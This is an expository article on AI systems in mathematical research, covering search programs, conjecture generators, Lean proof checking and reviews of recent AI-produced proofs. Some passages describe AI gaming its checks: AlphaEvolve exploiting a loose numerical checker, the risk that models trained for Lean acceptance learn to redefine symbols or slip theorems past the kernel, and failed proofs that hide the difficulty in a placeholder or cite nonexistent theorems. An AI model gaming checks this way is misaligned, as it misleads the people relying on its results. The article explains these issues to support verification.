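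The Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, was disproved by a counterexample in July 2026. It is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using polynomials. The conjecture was that if a map's Jacobian determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, other polynomials can reverse the map. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Levent Alpöge presented an explicit counterexample in three dimensions, discovered using Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. A program can check a map like this by multiplying out the polynomials to confirm that the determinant is constant. If two different inputs also give the same output, nothing can reverse the map.

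### A certificate small enough to check by hand

Consider a grid of nine points whose two coordinates are each 0, 1 or 2, with arithmetic that wraps around at 3, so that 2 + 1 = 0. Three different points form a line if their coordinates add up to 0 in both positions. A cap set is a set of points that contains no line, such as 00, 01, 10 and 11. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so checking this example only requires confirming, for each of its six pairs, that the third point is not in the set.

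| Pair | Third point on the line |
|---|---|
| 00 and 01 | 02 |
| 00 and 10 | 20 |
| 00 and 11 | 22 |
| 01 and 10 | 22 |
| 01 and 11 | 21 |
| 10 and 11 | 12 |

None of the third points is in the set, which proves that a cap set of four points exists. Proving that four is the maximum requires ruling out all 126 sets of five points.

In 2023 DeepMind's FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the largest previously known had 496. A program can check all 130,816 pairs of its points in well under a second. It can't check every set of 513 points from the 6,561 available, because there are more than 10⁷⁰⁰ such sets. FunSearch's result therefore proves that the largest cap set has at least 512 points, but not that it has exactly 512.

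### AlphaEvolve and its 67 problems

FunSearch used a language model to write short Python functions that construct objects. It ran each function, scored the object and gave the best functions back to the model to vary. AlphaEvolve, its 2025 successor, can change whole programs of several hundred lines, and needs thousands of attempts from the language model where FunSearch needed millions. Its programs usually search for an object instead of constructing it directly. Each program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, so one slow call to the language model can start a search through millions of candidates.

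Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months, whereas the team needed a day or two for each.

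One of the improvements was a set of 112 points on a 64-by-64 grid, no three of which form an isosceles triangle. Other researchers had found 110 points and suspected that 112 were possible, but hadn't found them after months of trying. To check the set, a program confirms that each point's squared distances to the other 111 are all different. Squared distances on a grid are whole numbers, so rounding can't affect the answer.

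### Exploiting a weak checker

A search for high scores will also find objects that score well only because the checker is faulty. Georgiev and colleagues looked for a convex polygon in which every vertex is equally far from four others, which would refute a conjecture of Erdős. Their first checker treated distances as equal if they agreed to many decimal places. AlphaEvolve produced polygons with several vertices almost on top of each other, so the distances to them were almost equal. The team then divided each polygon's error by the square of its shortest side, which penalises such clusters. With this change, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex is equally far from three others, which mathematicians already knew to exist, but none in which every vertex is equally far from four.

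Rounding causes this kind of error because ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 digits, so it can't distinguish 1 from 1 + 10⁻¹⁷. Checking a function only at sample points is also risky. Suppose a function must never be negative, and a checker tests it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function −sin²(100πx) would pass, because it is exactly 0 at all those points, but it is negative everywhere between them.

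Exact arithmetic prevents rounding errors but can narrow the search. When Georgiev and colleagues looked for points and lines that meet as often as possible, they allowed only points with whole-number coordinates, which excludes some arrangements. Another way to deal with rounding errors is to score only what the program can guarantee. When looking for the largest sofa that can turn a corner in a corridor, the team counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the move.

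A very small error also doesn't prove that an exact solution exists. AlphaEvolve arranged seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius so that each touched all the others, with a total squared error of around 10⁻²³, but an arrangement that only nearly works could have an error that small. In this case, other mathematicians had already proved that an exact solution exists, using calculations that took months of computer time.

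Benchmarks of open problems have similar difficulties. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) introduces HorizonMath, which checks answers by program and requires no formal proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom note that it accepts a formula for a constant if the value matches to many digits. It therefore needs a language model to reject answers that simply contain those digits. Checkers can also miss correct answers, which led Epoch AI to drop two problems from its own benchmark in July 2026.

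### An infinite family needs a proof

AlphaEvolve can also write a program that constructs an object of any size. In one experiment, the team looked for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. The arithmetic wraps around at a prime number p. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction with

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points for every prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5 this gives 53 of the 125 points, and a program can easily check that they include a line in each of the 31 directions. It can do the same for 13 and 17, but not for infinitely many primes.

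The team therefore used another Google system, Deep Think, to write general proofs, and had AlphaProof translate one of them into Lean. The proof in four dimensions involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it themselves.

The disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture shows the same limit on a much more famous problem. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. A square grid with a spacing of 1 gives about 2n pairs. A finer grid can give more, because some distances occur in many directions. For example, 25 = 5² + 0² = 3² + 4², so most points in a large grid have 12 others at a distance of exactly 5. Shrinking the grid by a factor of 5 makes those distances 1 and gives about 6n pairs. With better choices of distance, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that the maximum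 number of pairs grows more slowly than n^(1+δ) for every fixed δ above 0.

No single arrangement can refute the conjecture, because it is about growth as n increases without limit. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved it with an infinite family of arrangements, each with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a positive constant. The mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014. With that value, the guaranteed number of pairs doesn't even reach 2n until n is about 3 × 10²¹, so nobody could confirm the result by counting.

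Erdős's grid consists of the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. He kept this number system and made the grid larger. The model's proof instead keeps the size limit on the numbers fixed and uses a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems. Mathematicians had considered other number systems, but Sawin explains that enlarging the grid in any one of them gives Erdős's result again, so nothing suggested that a sequence of systems would do better.

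Sawin and eight other mathematicians wrote a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), which gives a shorter, simplified proof that they checked themselves. Part of the proof is a finite calculation. It requires an infinite sequence of number systems, and a theorem by Golod and Shafarevich guarantees one if the number of relations in a certain algebraic structure is at most a quarter of the square of its number of generators. Using the primes 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 101, the mathematicians get five generators and at most six relations, just under the limit of 25/4. This is enough to refute the conjecture, although it gives a δ of only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) is part of the follow-up work on better exponents.

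The nine also commented individually. Timothy Gowers would have recommended the result to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation" if a person had written it. But he was relieved that it was a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer finding one without deep insight. Thomas Bloom noted that the result brought no powerful new geometric tools. Victor Wang thought checking had gone smoothly because the whole argument fits in a few pages, and that people might have been less willing to check a longer one. Melanie Matchett Wood warned that one success doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. She also objected that the model's paper did not properly cite closely related work.

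### Programs that make conjectures

Graffiti, a program Siemion Fajtlowicz developed in the 1980s, generates conjectured inequalities between numerical properties of graphs. (A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by edges.) *Conjecture of TxGraffiti* (2021) calls it the first program whose conjectures led to published mathematical research.

One result that Graffiti inspired compares a graph's independence number with its residue. The independence number is the size of the largest set of vertices with no edges between them. To find the residue, list how many edges each vertex has, in decreasing order. Remove the first number, d, subtract 1 from each of the next d numbers, and put the list back in order. Repeat until only zeros are left, and count them. For a ring of five vertices the steps are:

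2, 2, 2, 2, 2 → 2, 2, 1, 1 → 1, 1, 0 → 0, 0.

The residue and the independence number are both 2. A program could check millions of graphs this way without proving that the independence number is never smaller than the residue. Favaron, Mahéo and Saclé proved this for every graph.

A later program, TxGraffiti, starts with a table of graphs and their properties. *The Optimist* (2024) explains that to find an upper limit on one property, α, in terms of another, f, it looks for numbers m and b such that

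α ≤ m × f + b

for every relevant graph in the table, with as little slack as possible. The inequality fits the table because the program chose m and b to make it fit. That agreement is therefore no evidence that it holds for other graphs, and a mathematician has to test it on new ones or prove it.

*The Ramanujan Machine* (2019) describes a project that generates formulas for constants such as π and e. Most are continued fractions, in which each denominator contains another fraction. *Ramanujan in Computing Technology* (2021) gives this example:

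e = 3 − 1/(4 − 2/(5 − 3/(6 − …))).

Stopping after one, two and three fractions gives 2.75, 2.722 and 2.719, which approach the true value of about 2.718. The project's programs calculate many continued fractions and many simple expressions containing the constant. They look for a continued fraction and an expression that agree to a few digits, then recalculate both more precisely. A match doesn't explain why the two should be equal.

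### When agreement to 137 digits is not enough

Such matches are very unlikely to be coincidences. If a wrong formula gives effectively random digits, it has a chance of about 10⁻⁵⁰ of matching a constant to 50 digits. Testing a trillion wrong formulas would then produce

10¹² × 10⁻⁵⁰ = 10⁻³⁸

accidental matches on average. With only 10 digits the expected number would be 100, which is why the programs recalculate their first matches.

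But some wrong formulas are nearly right for a reason, so their errors aren't random. The mathematicians David and Jonathan Borwein studied a well-known example. The area under the curve sin(x)/x from 0 to infinity is exactly π/2. Multiplying the curve by sin(x/3)/(x/3) doesn't change the area, nor does multiplying the result by further factors with 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13 in place of 3. Multiplying by the next factor, with 15, reduces the area by about 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

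The area equals π/2 only while the sum 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 + … is no more than 1. The sum is 0.955 when it ends at 1/13, and adding 1/15 brings it to 1.022. Each factor has the same effect as blurring the edges of a flat-topped shape, and the area corresponds to the height at the shape's centre. That height stays the same until the blurring reaches the centre, and then changes only slightly at first.

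Calculating 50 digits would reveal this failure, but not the failure of a similar pattern. Multiplying by 2 cos(x) as well lets the sum go up to 2 before the area changes. The area is exactly π/2 for 56 cases in a row, up to the factor with 111. Adding the factor with 113 makes it too small by about 2 × 10⁻¹³⁸. Someone who calculated 137 digits and relied on the chance argument would be almost certain of a false formula.

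### What happened to the machines' conjectures

Mathematicians have proved many of the Ramanujan Machine's formulas. Yamamoto (2024), in *Proof and generalization of conjectures of Ramanujan Machine*, proved seven by one method and another 31 as special cases of a single theorem. Counting formulas can therefore exaggerate how much a program has discovered. *A Note on the Ramanujan Machine* (2022) found that a computer could prove several of the formulas with almost no effort. Others were harder, and in 2021 most of the formulas for Catalan's constant, a number that appears in some infinite sums, were still unproved.

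The record for Graffiti and its successors mostly lists successes. Davila (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning generated conjectures with TxGraffiti*, reports that the program's conjectures have led to several journal publications. There doesn't seem to be a full count, for any of these programs, of the conjectures that have been proved, refuted or found in older work. Without one, nobody can calculate the programs' precision.

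### Searching for formal proofs

A study with a fixed list of problems gives a clearer success rate. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) tested Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus on two lists of open problems written in Lean. The system settled 9 of 353 statements of Erdős problems and 44 of 492 conjectures from the OEIS, the encyclopedia of integer sequences.

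The system uses a language model to edit a Lean file in which placeholders mark the unproved steps. Lean reports any errors, and the model tries again. The full version also calls AlphaProof to fill gaps and keeps a collection of partial proofs that a cheaper model ranks. A basic version without these additions solved the same nine Erdős statements but cost more on the hardest ones. The team compared the versions only on those nine, so the comparison can't show whether the basic version would have solved others.

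Each success cost a few hundred dollars, not counting the failed attempts. If each of the 353 attempts had cost $300, the nine successes would have cost about $12,000 each. The true figure may be higher, because unsuccessful attempts ran to the system's limit.

Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine statements belong to seven problems, and that the system unambiguously resolved four of them. Two others remain open because the system settled only two of the three parts of one and only a variant of the other.

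The last of the seven and problem 125, one of the four, both depended on the meaning of "density". Problem 125 concerns the set of numbers that contain only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and the set that contain only 0 and 1 in base 4. Adding a number from the first set to one from the second can give any number from 0 to 61, but not 62 or 63. Erdős and others asked in 1996 whether the sums have positive density, which roughly means that they continue to make up a fixed share of all numbers.

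The original Lean version used natural density, which exists only if the share settles to one value. The system found a proof for that version, and the researchers realised that the question should have been about lower density, which is defined even if the share keeps rising and falling. The system also solved the corrected version, showing that the lower density is zero. This means the share repeatedly falls arbitrarily close to zero, despite the unbroken run at the start.

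For the OEIS problems, the system first had to prove that each Lean definition gave the right first few terms of the sequence. This check catches many mistakes in the definition but can miss a mistake in the conjecture itself, so the researchers reviewed all 44 solved statements by hand and found them correct.

Even experts can misunderstand the question. The system solved one of Ben Green's open problems for real-valued functions, but Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. Approximate calculations then suggested a counterexample to the intended version, and the system proved in Lean that the counterexample was correct.

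The failed attempts show why a complete formal proof matters. The system often left the whole difficulty in one unproved step that merely restated the problem. In other attempts, it relied on supposedly established theorems that did not exist. A hurried reader might miss either flaw, but Lean does not accept a proof that contains a placeholder.

### What later models have solved

Later models did much better on the OEIS list. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, tested general-purpose models on the same 492 conjectures, with a few simple tools and a budget of up to $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147, or 30%, at an average cost of $10 per success. With $200 per conjecture, Claude Fable 5 settled 44 of a random sample of 100. Access to 476,000 mathematics papers didn't help.

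Some of these successes may not answer the original questions, because Adamczewski did not check all the Lean statements and thinks some are probably wrong. A second proof checker rejected solutions to five conjectures whose statements had an unusual defect, and accepted solutions to two others that the first checker had failed to finish checking. These changes reduced Claude Opus 4.8's total to 144.

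The Erdős problems remained much harder. Bloom chose the most interesting and apparently difficult ones for Epoch AI's benchmark of 68 conjectures. With a budget of $300 per conjecture, GPT-6 Astra settled two, and four other models settled none. Further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, some with larger budgets, brought its total to five, at a cost of over $220,000. These attempts came before OpenAI's much larger release of October 2026.

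One of the five was Erdős's first serious problem, from 1931. It asks how small the largest number in a set can be if no two different selections from the set have the same sum. The sets 1, 2, 4, 8 and 3, 5, 6, 7 both have this property, but the second has a smaller largest number. Erdős conjectured that for n numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that no such fraction exists. As with unit distances, disproving the conjecture required an infinite family of examples and a proof. In its current form, the proof doesn't show how many numbers a set needs before its largest falls below a given fraction of 2ⁿ.

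### True but not interesting

A program can produce endless true statements that no mathematician wants. For example, a proof that a graph's independence number is at least its residue also shows that it is at least the residue minus 1, minus 2 and so on. *Automated conjecturing with TxGraffiti* (2024) calls this the "too-many-statements" problem. To limit it, Graffiti keeps a new inequality only if it gives a tighter limit than all the existing ones for at least one graph in its collection. This removes weak statements, but a tight inequality between two obscure properties may still be useless.

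Volunteer editors had approved the OEIS entries, and Tsoukalas and colleagues then asked Google's Gemini model to choose, from 2,649 conjectures, 500 that were interesting and nontrivial but not famous. Even so, one contributor, Zhi-Wei Sun, had proposed 37% of the final list, and 47% of the conjectures concern sequences whose entries cite no outside work. Many of the conjectures may have stayed open only because few people had tried to prove them.

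A problem associated with a famous mathematician isn't necessarily hard, either. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes most of the Erdős problems that AI had solved by January 2026 as easy, and one of them was a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad team selection test.

Bloom therefore chose the 68 conjectures by his own judgement, including only those whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had written it. He calls the choice "very personal and subjective", and seven of the problems concern one of his favourite topics. The scores depend heavily on the choice of problems. GPT-5.5 settled 26% of the OEIS conjectures with $50 each, but none of Bloom's with $300.

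## Mathematics: proof checking by computer at scale

Counterexamples account for only 78 of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October 2026 release, according to Leech and colleagues. Most of the others need general proofs, which nobody can check by examining a single object. OpenAI also supplied many of these proofs in Lean, a form that a computer can check.

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. At that level, even a modest theorem takes too many steps for people to check by hand, so they use programs called proof assistants. Lean is the most popular among mathematicians.

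### How Lean checks a proof

This is a complete Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_add_even (a b : ℕ)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by rw [hk, hm, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first three lines, up to the symbol `:=`, are the statement. In words, if a is twice some number k and b is twice some number m, then a + b is twice some number n. The other lines are instructions for building the proof. The two `obtain` lines name k and m. The last line sets n to k + m, then uses substitution to show that 2k + 2m = 2(k + m). If it set n to k × m instead, the substitution would fail and Lean would report an error.

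Lean treats a statement as a type, like the types "whole number" or "text" that programmers give to data. A proof of the statement is an object of that type. If the statement is that a number with some property exists, the object is a pair containing such a number and a proof that it has the property. Lean follows the instructions to build this object, called the proof term, with every step written out. A small program called the kernel then checks that the term has the right type. As *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) explains, a proof that passes the kernel establishes its statement, so nobody has to read the proof.

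This arrangement makes it safe to accept proofs from unreliable sources. An AI model or a complicated search program may write the instructions, but the kernel will reject any faulty proof term they produce.

Every proof rests on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones. The first treats logically equivalent statements as equal, the second lets mathematicians group objects into classes, and the third is a form of the axiom of choice. Users can add their own axioms, and a false one would let them prove anything. A command lists the axioms that a theorem depends on.

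In Lean, the word `sorry` stands in for an unproved step. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes how mathematicians use it to continue with the rest of a project, including results that depend on the unproved one. Lean prints a warning and adds a special axiom to the list of axioms the theorem depends on, so a reader can easily see that the proof is incomplete.

Hales discusses Lean's reliability partly in terms of its logic, a form of type theory called the calculus of inductive constructions. In 1997 Benjamin Werner showed how to translate ordinary set theory into this logic, and how to translate one version of the logic back into set theory with some extra assumptions about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore imply one in the extended set theory, which few mathematicians expect. Lean's kernel could still have a programming error, but users can reduce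 that risk by running a proof through a second, independently written checker, as Adamczewski did with the conjectures from the encyclopedia of integer sequences.

### What a reader still has to check

The kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended, so a reader still has to check the statement, the definitions it uses and the list of axioms.

Some of Lean's conventions can mislead a mathematician. Subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and dividing a number by zero also gives 0. The equation (n − 1) + 1 = n, which looks true for every n, is therefore false in Lean when the natural number n is 0. Contradictory assumptions are more dangerous, because anything can be proved from them. If the theorem about even numbers also assumed that a is less than a, Lean would accept a proof that a + b is odd.

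The difficulty of this check depends on the subject. According to Leech and colleagues, the formal statement that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8 is nine lines long and uses mathlib's existing definition of the function. A number theorist can read it in a few minutes, but a statement about a new physical theory may require hundreds of unfamiliar definitions. Someone outside OpenAI has also repeated the check for the zeta function result.

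Authors can make it easier to compare a paper's statements with their Lean versions. AI systems largely wrote and formalised *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026) under its author's direction. The paper lists the outside results that its Lean proof assumes. Its code repository matches each numbered statement to the Lean version and records differences in form, such as an exact constant in Lean where the text gives only a rate of growth. The author also checked the main Lean definitions and statements. OpenAI writes similar notes on scope. *LeanReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for reviewing whether Lean projects match the intended mathematics, cites one about a result in group theory.

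*PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool that links each assumption in a Lean theorem to the matching phrase in the source paper and marks those the paper leaves implicit. The source paper's author can then confirm the assumptions one at a time without reading any Lean proofs.

A submission can also pass without proving the intended theorem, because Lean is a full programming language and a file can run its own code while Lean processes it. That code could change the meaning of a familiar symbol or add a theorem to Lean's records without sending it through the kernel. An AI system trained to produce files that Lean accepts may learn such tricks without anyone intending it.

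Lean's developers provide a tool called Comparator to guard against them. Whoever sets the problem writes a trusted file with the definitions and the statement, and puts `sorry` where the proof should go. Comparator compiles the submission in an isolated environment so that its code can't interfere with the check. It then confirms that the submission proves the trusted statement with the trusted definitions, rejects any axiom that isn't on an approved list, and runs the proof through the kernel again. Comparator can't detect a mistake in the trusted statement.

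### Formalisation by AI

Until recently, people had to translate proofs into formal language themselves. Hales gives the example of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. Its formal proof took about 20 work-years and has some 500,000 lines.

AI systems now do much of this translation, which Hales calls autoformalisation. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. formalised the prime number theorem, but people had to step in whenever its system got stuck. In March 2026 it announced a formal proof of the best sphere packing in 24 dimensions. On 4 September Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 13 million lines of Lean produced in 11 days. That is about 1.2 million lines a day, compared with 25,000 lines per work-year for the Kepler conjecture. Kevin Buzzard had started a project to formalise the same theorem in 2024, with funding for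 several years. He planned to assume, at first, the mathematics known by about the 1980s.

Lines are a poor measure of mathematical content, however. Later pruning cut Math Inc.'s proof in 24 dimensions from about 500,000 lines to about 200,000. All of mathlib, with nearly 300,000 theorems, has only 2.5 million lines, so the Fermat proof is probably far longer than it needs to be. Extra length makes a proof harder for people to reuse but doesn't make it less valid.

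Formalising less familiar papers is a better way to find errors than formalising Fermat's Last Theorem, which nobody seriously doubted even before September. *PaperFormalizer* describes a tool for doing this and reports tests on some of its team's own work. For a paper on optimal transport, the tool proved all 12 results as printed. For a paper on neural causal models, it proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two that could not be repaired, though neither was a main result.

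### OpenAI's August and October releases

In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems, including some in coding theory, group theory and cryptography. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an internal version of the company's Astra model found the arguments, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. Finding all ten solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 in computing at OpenAI's usual prices.

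The October release was much larger, and Lean covered it less completely. The 372 problems are about 9% of the 4,000 or so that OpenAI gave the model. If the company's classification is right, the model fully solved about 234 problems, or 6% of those it tried, and special cases of another 100. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%. Comparing the two rates gives little evidence about whether the model got better or worse, because the problems may have differed greatly in difficulty.

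Reports differ on how many of the results have Lean proofs. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) gave 162 of the 722 manuscripts (22%) on 8 October. Two days later, Leech and colleagues put the share at 42%, which matches Signal Desk's count of 300 out of 719 manuscripts. The lower figure may count groups of results instead of manuscripts, since 162 is 44% of the 372 groups. On any of these counts, most of the manuscripts had no Lean proof of their main result in early October. OpenAI promised to add more formalisations as it obtained them.

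A group often contains several manuscripts, some of which depend on others, so an error can affect several at once. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of one sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. The three manuscripts probably had no complete Lean proof, because such a proof would have had to avoid the error.

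The same kind of dependence could spread other errors. Four more papers in the release cite the zeta-function result, which is fairly safe to rely on because it has a Lean proof with a short statement. The manuscript on equations with solutions in fractions is less secure, because nobody had confirmed the two new results it relies on by 10 October.

### Errors in the written proofs

By 10 October OpenAI had repaired another 14 manuscripts. With the three withdrawals, 17 of the 722 manuscripts (2.4%) had known errors. The true share must be higher, because few people had read any of the manuscripts closely after four days. Leech and colleagues point out that such repairs are normal in research mathematics.

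A closer review of a small number of papers found many more mistakes. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports running an AI reviewer called OSVerify on 11 OpenAI preprints, each of which claimed to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. OSVerify found nontrivial mistakes in all 11, which human experts confirmed, but the main conclusions still held after revision. The preprints were not a random sample, but the result suggests that manuscripts often contain a wrong step and much less often a false main theorem.

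OSVerify works in two stages. The first divides a proof into smaller and smaller pieces and looks for possible errors in each. The second examines each suspected error several times and decides whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. Nie and colleagues designed OSVerify for cases where most candidate proofs are wrong, no automatic checker is available and experts have little time. They want it to reject as many wrong proofs as possible while rejecting very few correct ones.

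One test used solutions to research problems from First Proof and let the reviewer reject at most 5% of the correct proofs. A fairly weak language model that voted on each proof 16 times caught 36% of the wrong ones. OSVerify, using the same model, caught 58%. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate proofs are correct. To find 95 of them, experts would have to read about 672 proofs with voting and 473 with OSVerify. Experts would have much less to read with OSVerify, but four out of five of the remaining proofs would still be wrong, so it can't replace an expert or Lean.

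AI reviewers can also miss mistakes that other reviewers find. Nie and colleagues describe a paper proving the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 50 years. OSVerify found a mistake in an early version of the paper that human readers and 12 rounds of review by other AI systems had missed.

The table sets out what remains to be checked for a manuscript with and without a Lean proof of its main result.

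| | With a Lean proof | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| The main theorem follows from the axioms | The kernel has confirmed it | Experts must read the argument |
| The formal statement matches the announced result | A reader must confirm it | There is no formal statement to compare |
| Every step in the written text is right | A reader must confirm it | Experts must read the argument |
| The result is new and credits earlier work | Experts must search the literature | Experts must search the literature |

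The warning that *OpenAI Math Collection* quotes about unformalised results is therefore about the theorems themselves. Formalised results can have issues too, but these are more likely to be in the explanation, the credit or the match between the formal statement and the claim.

### When the Lean proof differs from the paper

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The proof showed that a solution can blow up (stop being smooth after a finite time) when an outside force acts on the fluid. It came with a Lean version. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the two versions don't contain the same argument.

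Bastounis and colleagues first show how this can happen with a simple example. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A faulty proof of this might factorise the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the product is −1 and the polynomial is 1. They gave this proof to GPT-6 Astra and asked for a Lean version. The model returned a proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted it, but the original argument was still wrong.

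Their first example from the Navier–Stokes paper concerns a lemma that bounds the solution φ of a simpler equation, Nφ = F. F is a known function of two variables that repeats in both directions, and N takes a derivative in a fixed direction. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of φ using m + 4 derivatives of F, but the corresponding Lean theorems require m + 5.

The difference comes from how each version adds up the waves that make up the function. Solving the equation can multiply a wave of frequency k by roughly 1 + |k|, which uses up one derivative of F. The paper uses m + 4 derivatives, leaving terms that shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³, while the Lean version uses m + 5, leaving terms that shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)⁴. Both sums are finite, because in two dimensions any power above 2 is enough. F has derivatives of every order, so needing one more doesn't affect the final theorem, but Lean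 hasn't confirmed the paper's stronger bound.

In the second example, the paper bounds a term involving the fluid's pressure using only the size of the difference between two velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how quickly that difference changes from place to place, and the Lean code derives it differently. Bastounis and colleagues say that neither bound easily converts into the other.

They attribute the mismatch to how AI systems produce such proofs. A system revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it as a proof of the main theorem, and nothing in that procedure rewards it for following the paper. If the paper contains a mistake, the system has to find a different argument.

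*FaithSieve* (2026) describes the same problem for single steps. If a written proof goes from a to b and then from b to c, a Lean proof that a implies c doesn't show that either step is right.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the blow-up theorem, and they don't claim that the Navier–Stokes paper is wrong. Their objection matters to a mathematician who wants to use one of the paper's lemmas, since the lemma may be stronger than anything Lean has checked. That mathematician should cite the Lean version or check the written argument. Bastounis and colleagues recommend that written proofs with Lean versions be peer reviewed like any others.

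Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical text, because the general problem is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This matters less in practice, because it only rules out a method that works for every text. People can't resolve every ambiguity either, and authors can usually say what they meant. Bastounis and colleagues found manual checking slow and delicate, but with some guidance about where to look, GPT-6 Astra took about three minutes to identify each of the two differences in the Navier–Stokes proof. AI may therefore be useful for finding mismatches that it introduces.

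### Proof as something people share

The argument over whether a machine's approval is enough is much older than Lean. In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process. They read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it, and use the result in other work, where a mistake is likely to show up. The three doubted that computer verifications of programs could earn the same trust, because they were too long and tedious for anyone to read or discuss.

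Their argument is weaker today as an objection to the correctness of formal proofs. A mathematician can trust a 13-million-line proof of a clearly stated theorem without reading it, because the kernel has checked every line and others can rerun the check. But the kernel can't replace the social process, in which mathematicians discussing a proof may notice that its statement is too weak, find a simpler argument or realise that someone else had the main idea first.

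People who work with formal proofs disagree about how much of this work people should do themselves. Hales values consistency and reliability most in mathematics, and formalisation directly serves both. *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) is less favourable to leaving the work to machines. It describes AI-written Lean repositories as floating around the internet, "unsure of where or how they fit into the mathematical literature", and argues that mathematics would be better off if people learned Lean and made it their own. Someone who formalises a proof personally has to understand every definition, and may discover a better way to organise the subject.

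### The review of the Yang–Mills proof

The most thorough human review of an AI-generated formal proof so far concerns quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used the theory for decades, but nobody had shown that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In autumn 2026 OpenAI gave a proof, with a Lean version, to a committee of five experts led by the physicist David Gross.

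A computer could check whether the Lean proof was valid, so the committee spent little effort on that. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the proof's definitions and statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the Lean version agreed with the written treatment.

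This check found a problem. In a later statement, Douglas and colleagues explain that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Similarly, if someone formalised a request for a prime number above 100 as a request for any number above 100, Lean would accept 102. The committee wrote stronger tests of its own, and OpenAI's submission passed them, so the existence of the theory is proved.

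Neither the kernel nor Comparator could have found this weakness, because the proof correctly established the statement it came with. Finding it took people who knew which properties make a theory a Yang–Mills theory. The five members all had that expertise and still needed weeks to assess one submission, whereas OpenAI's October release had 372 groups of results.

The committee also concluded that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on. Melanie Matchett Wood had made a similar complaint about the unit-distance paper in May. Lean cannot detect a missing citation. OpenAI has said it will improve citations and explanations in future releases, and it published its October results with procedures for revising and citing the papers.

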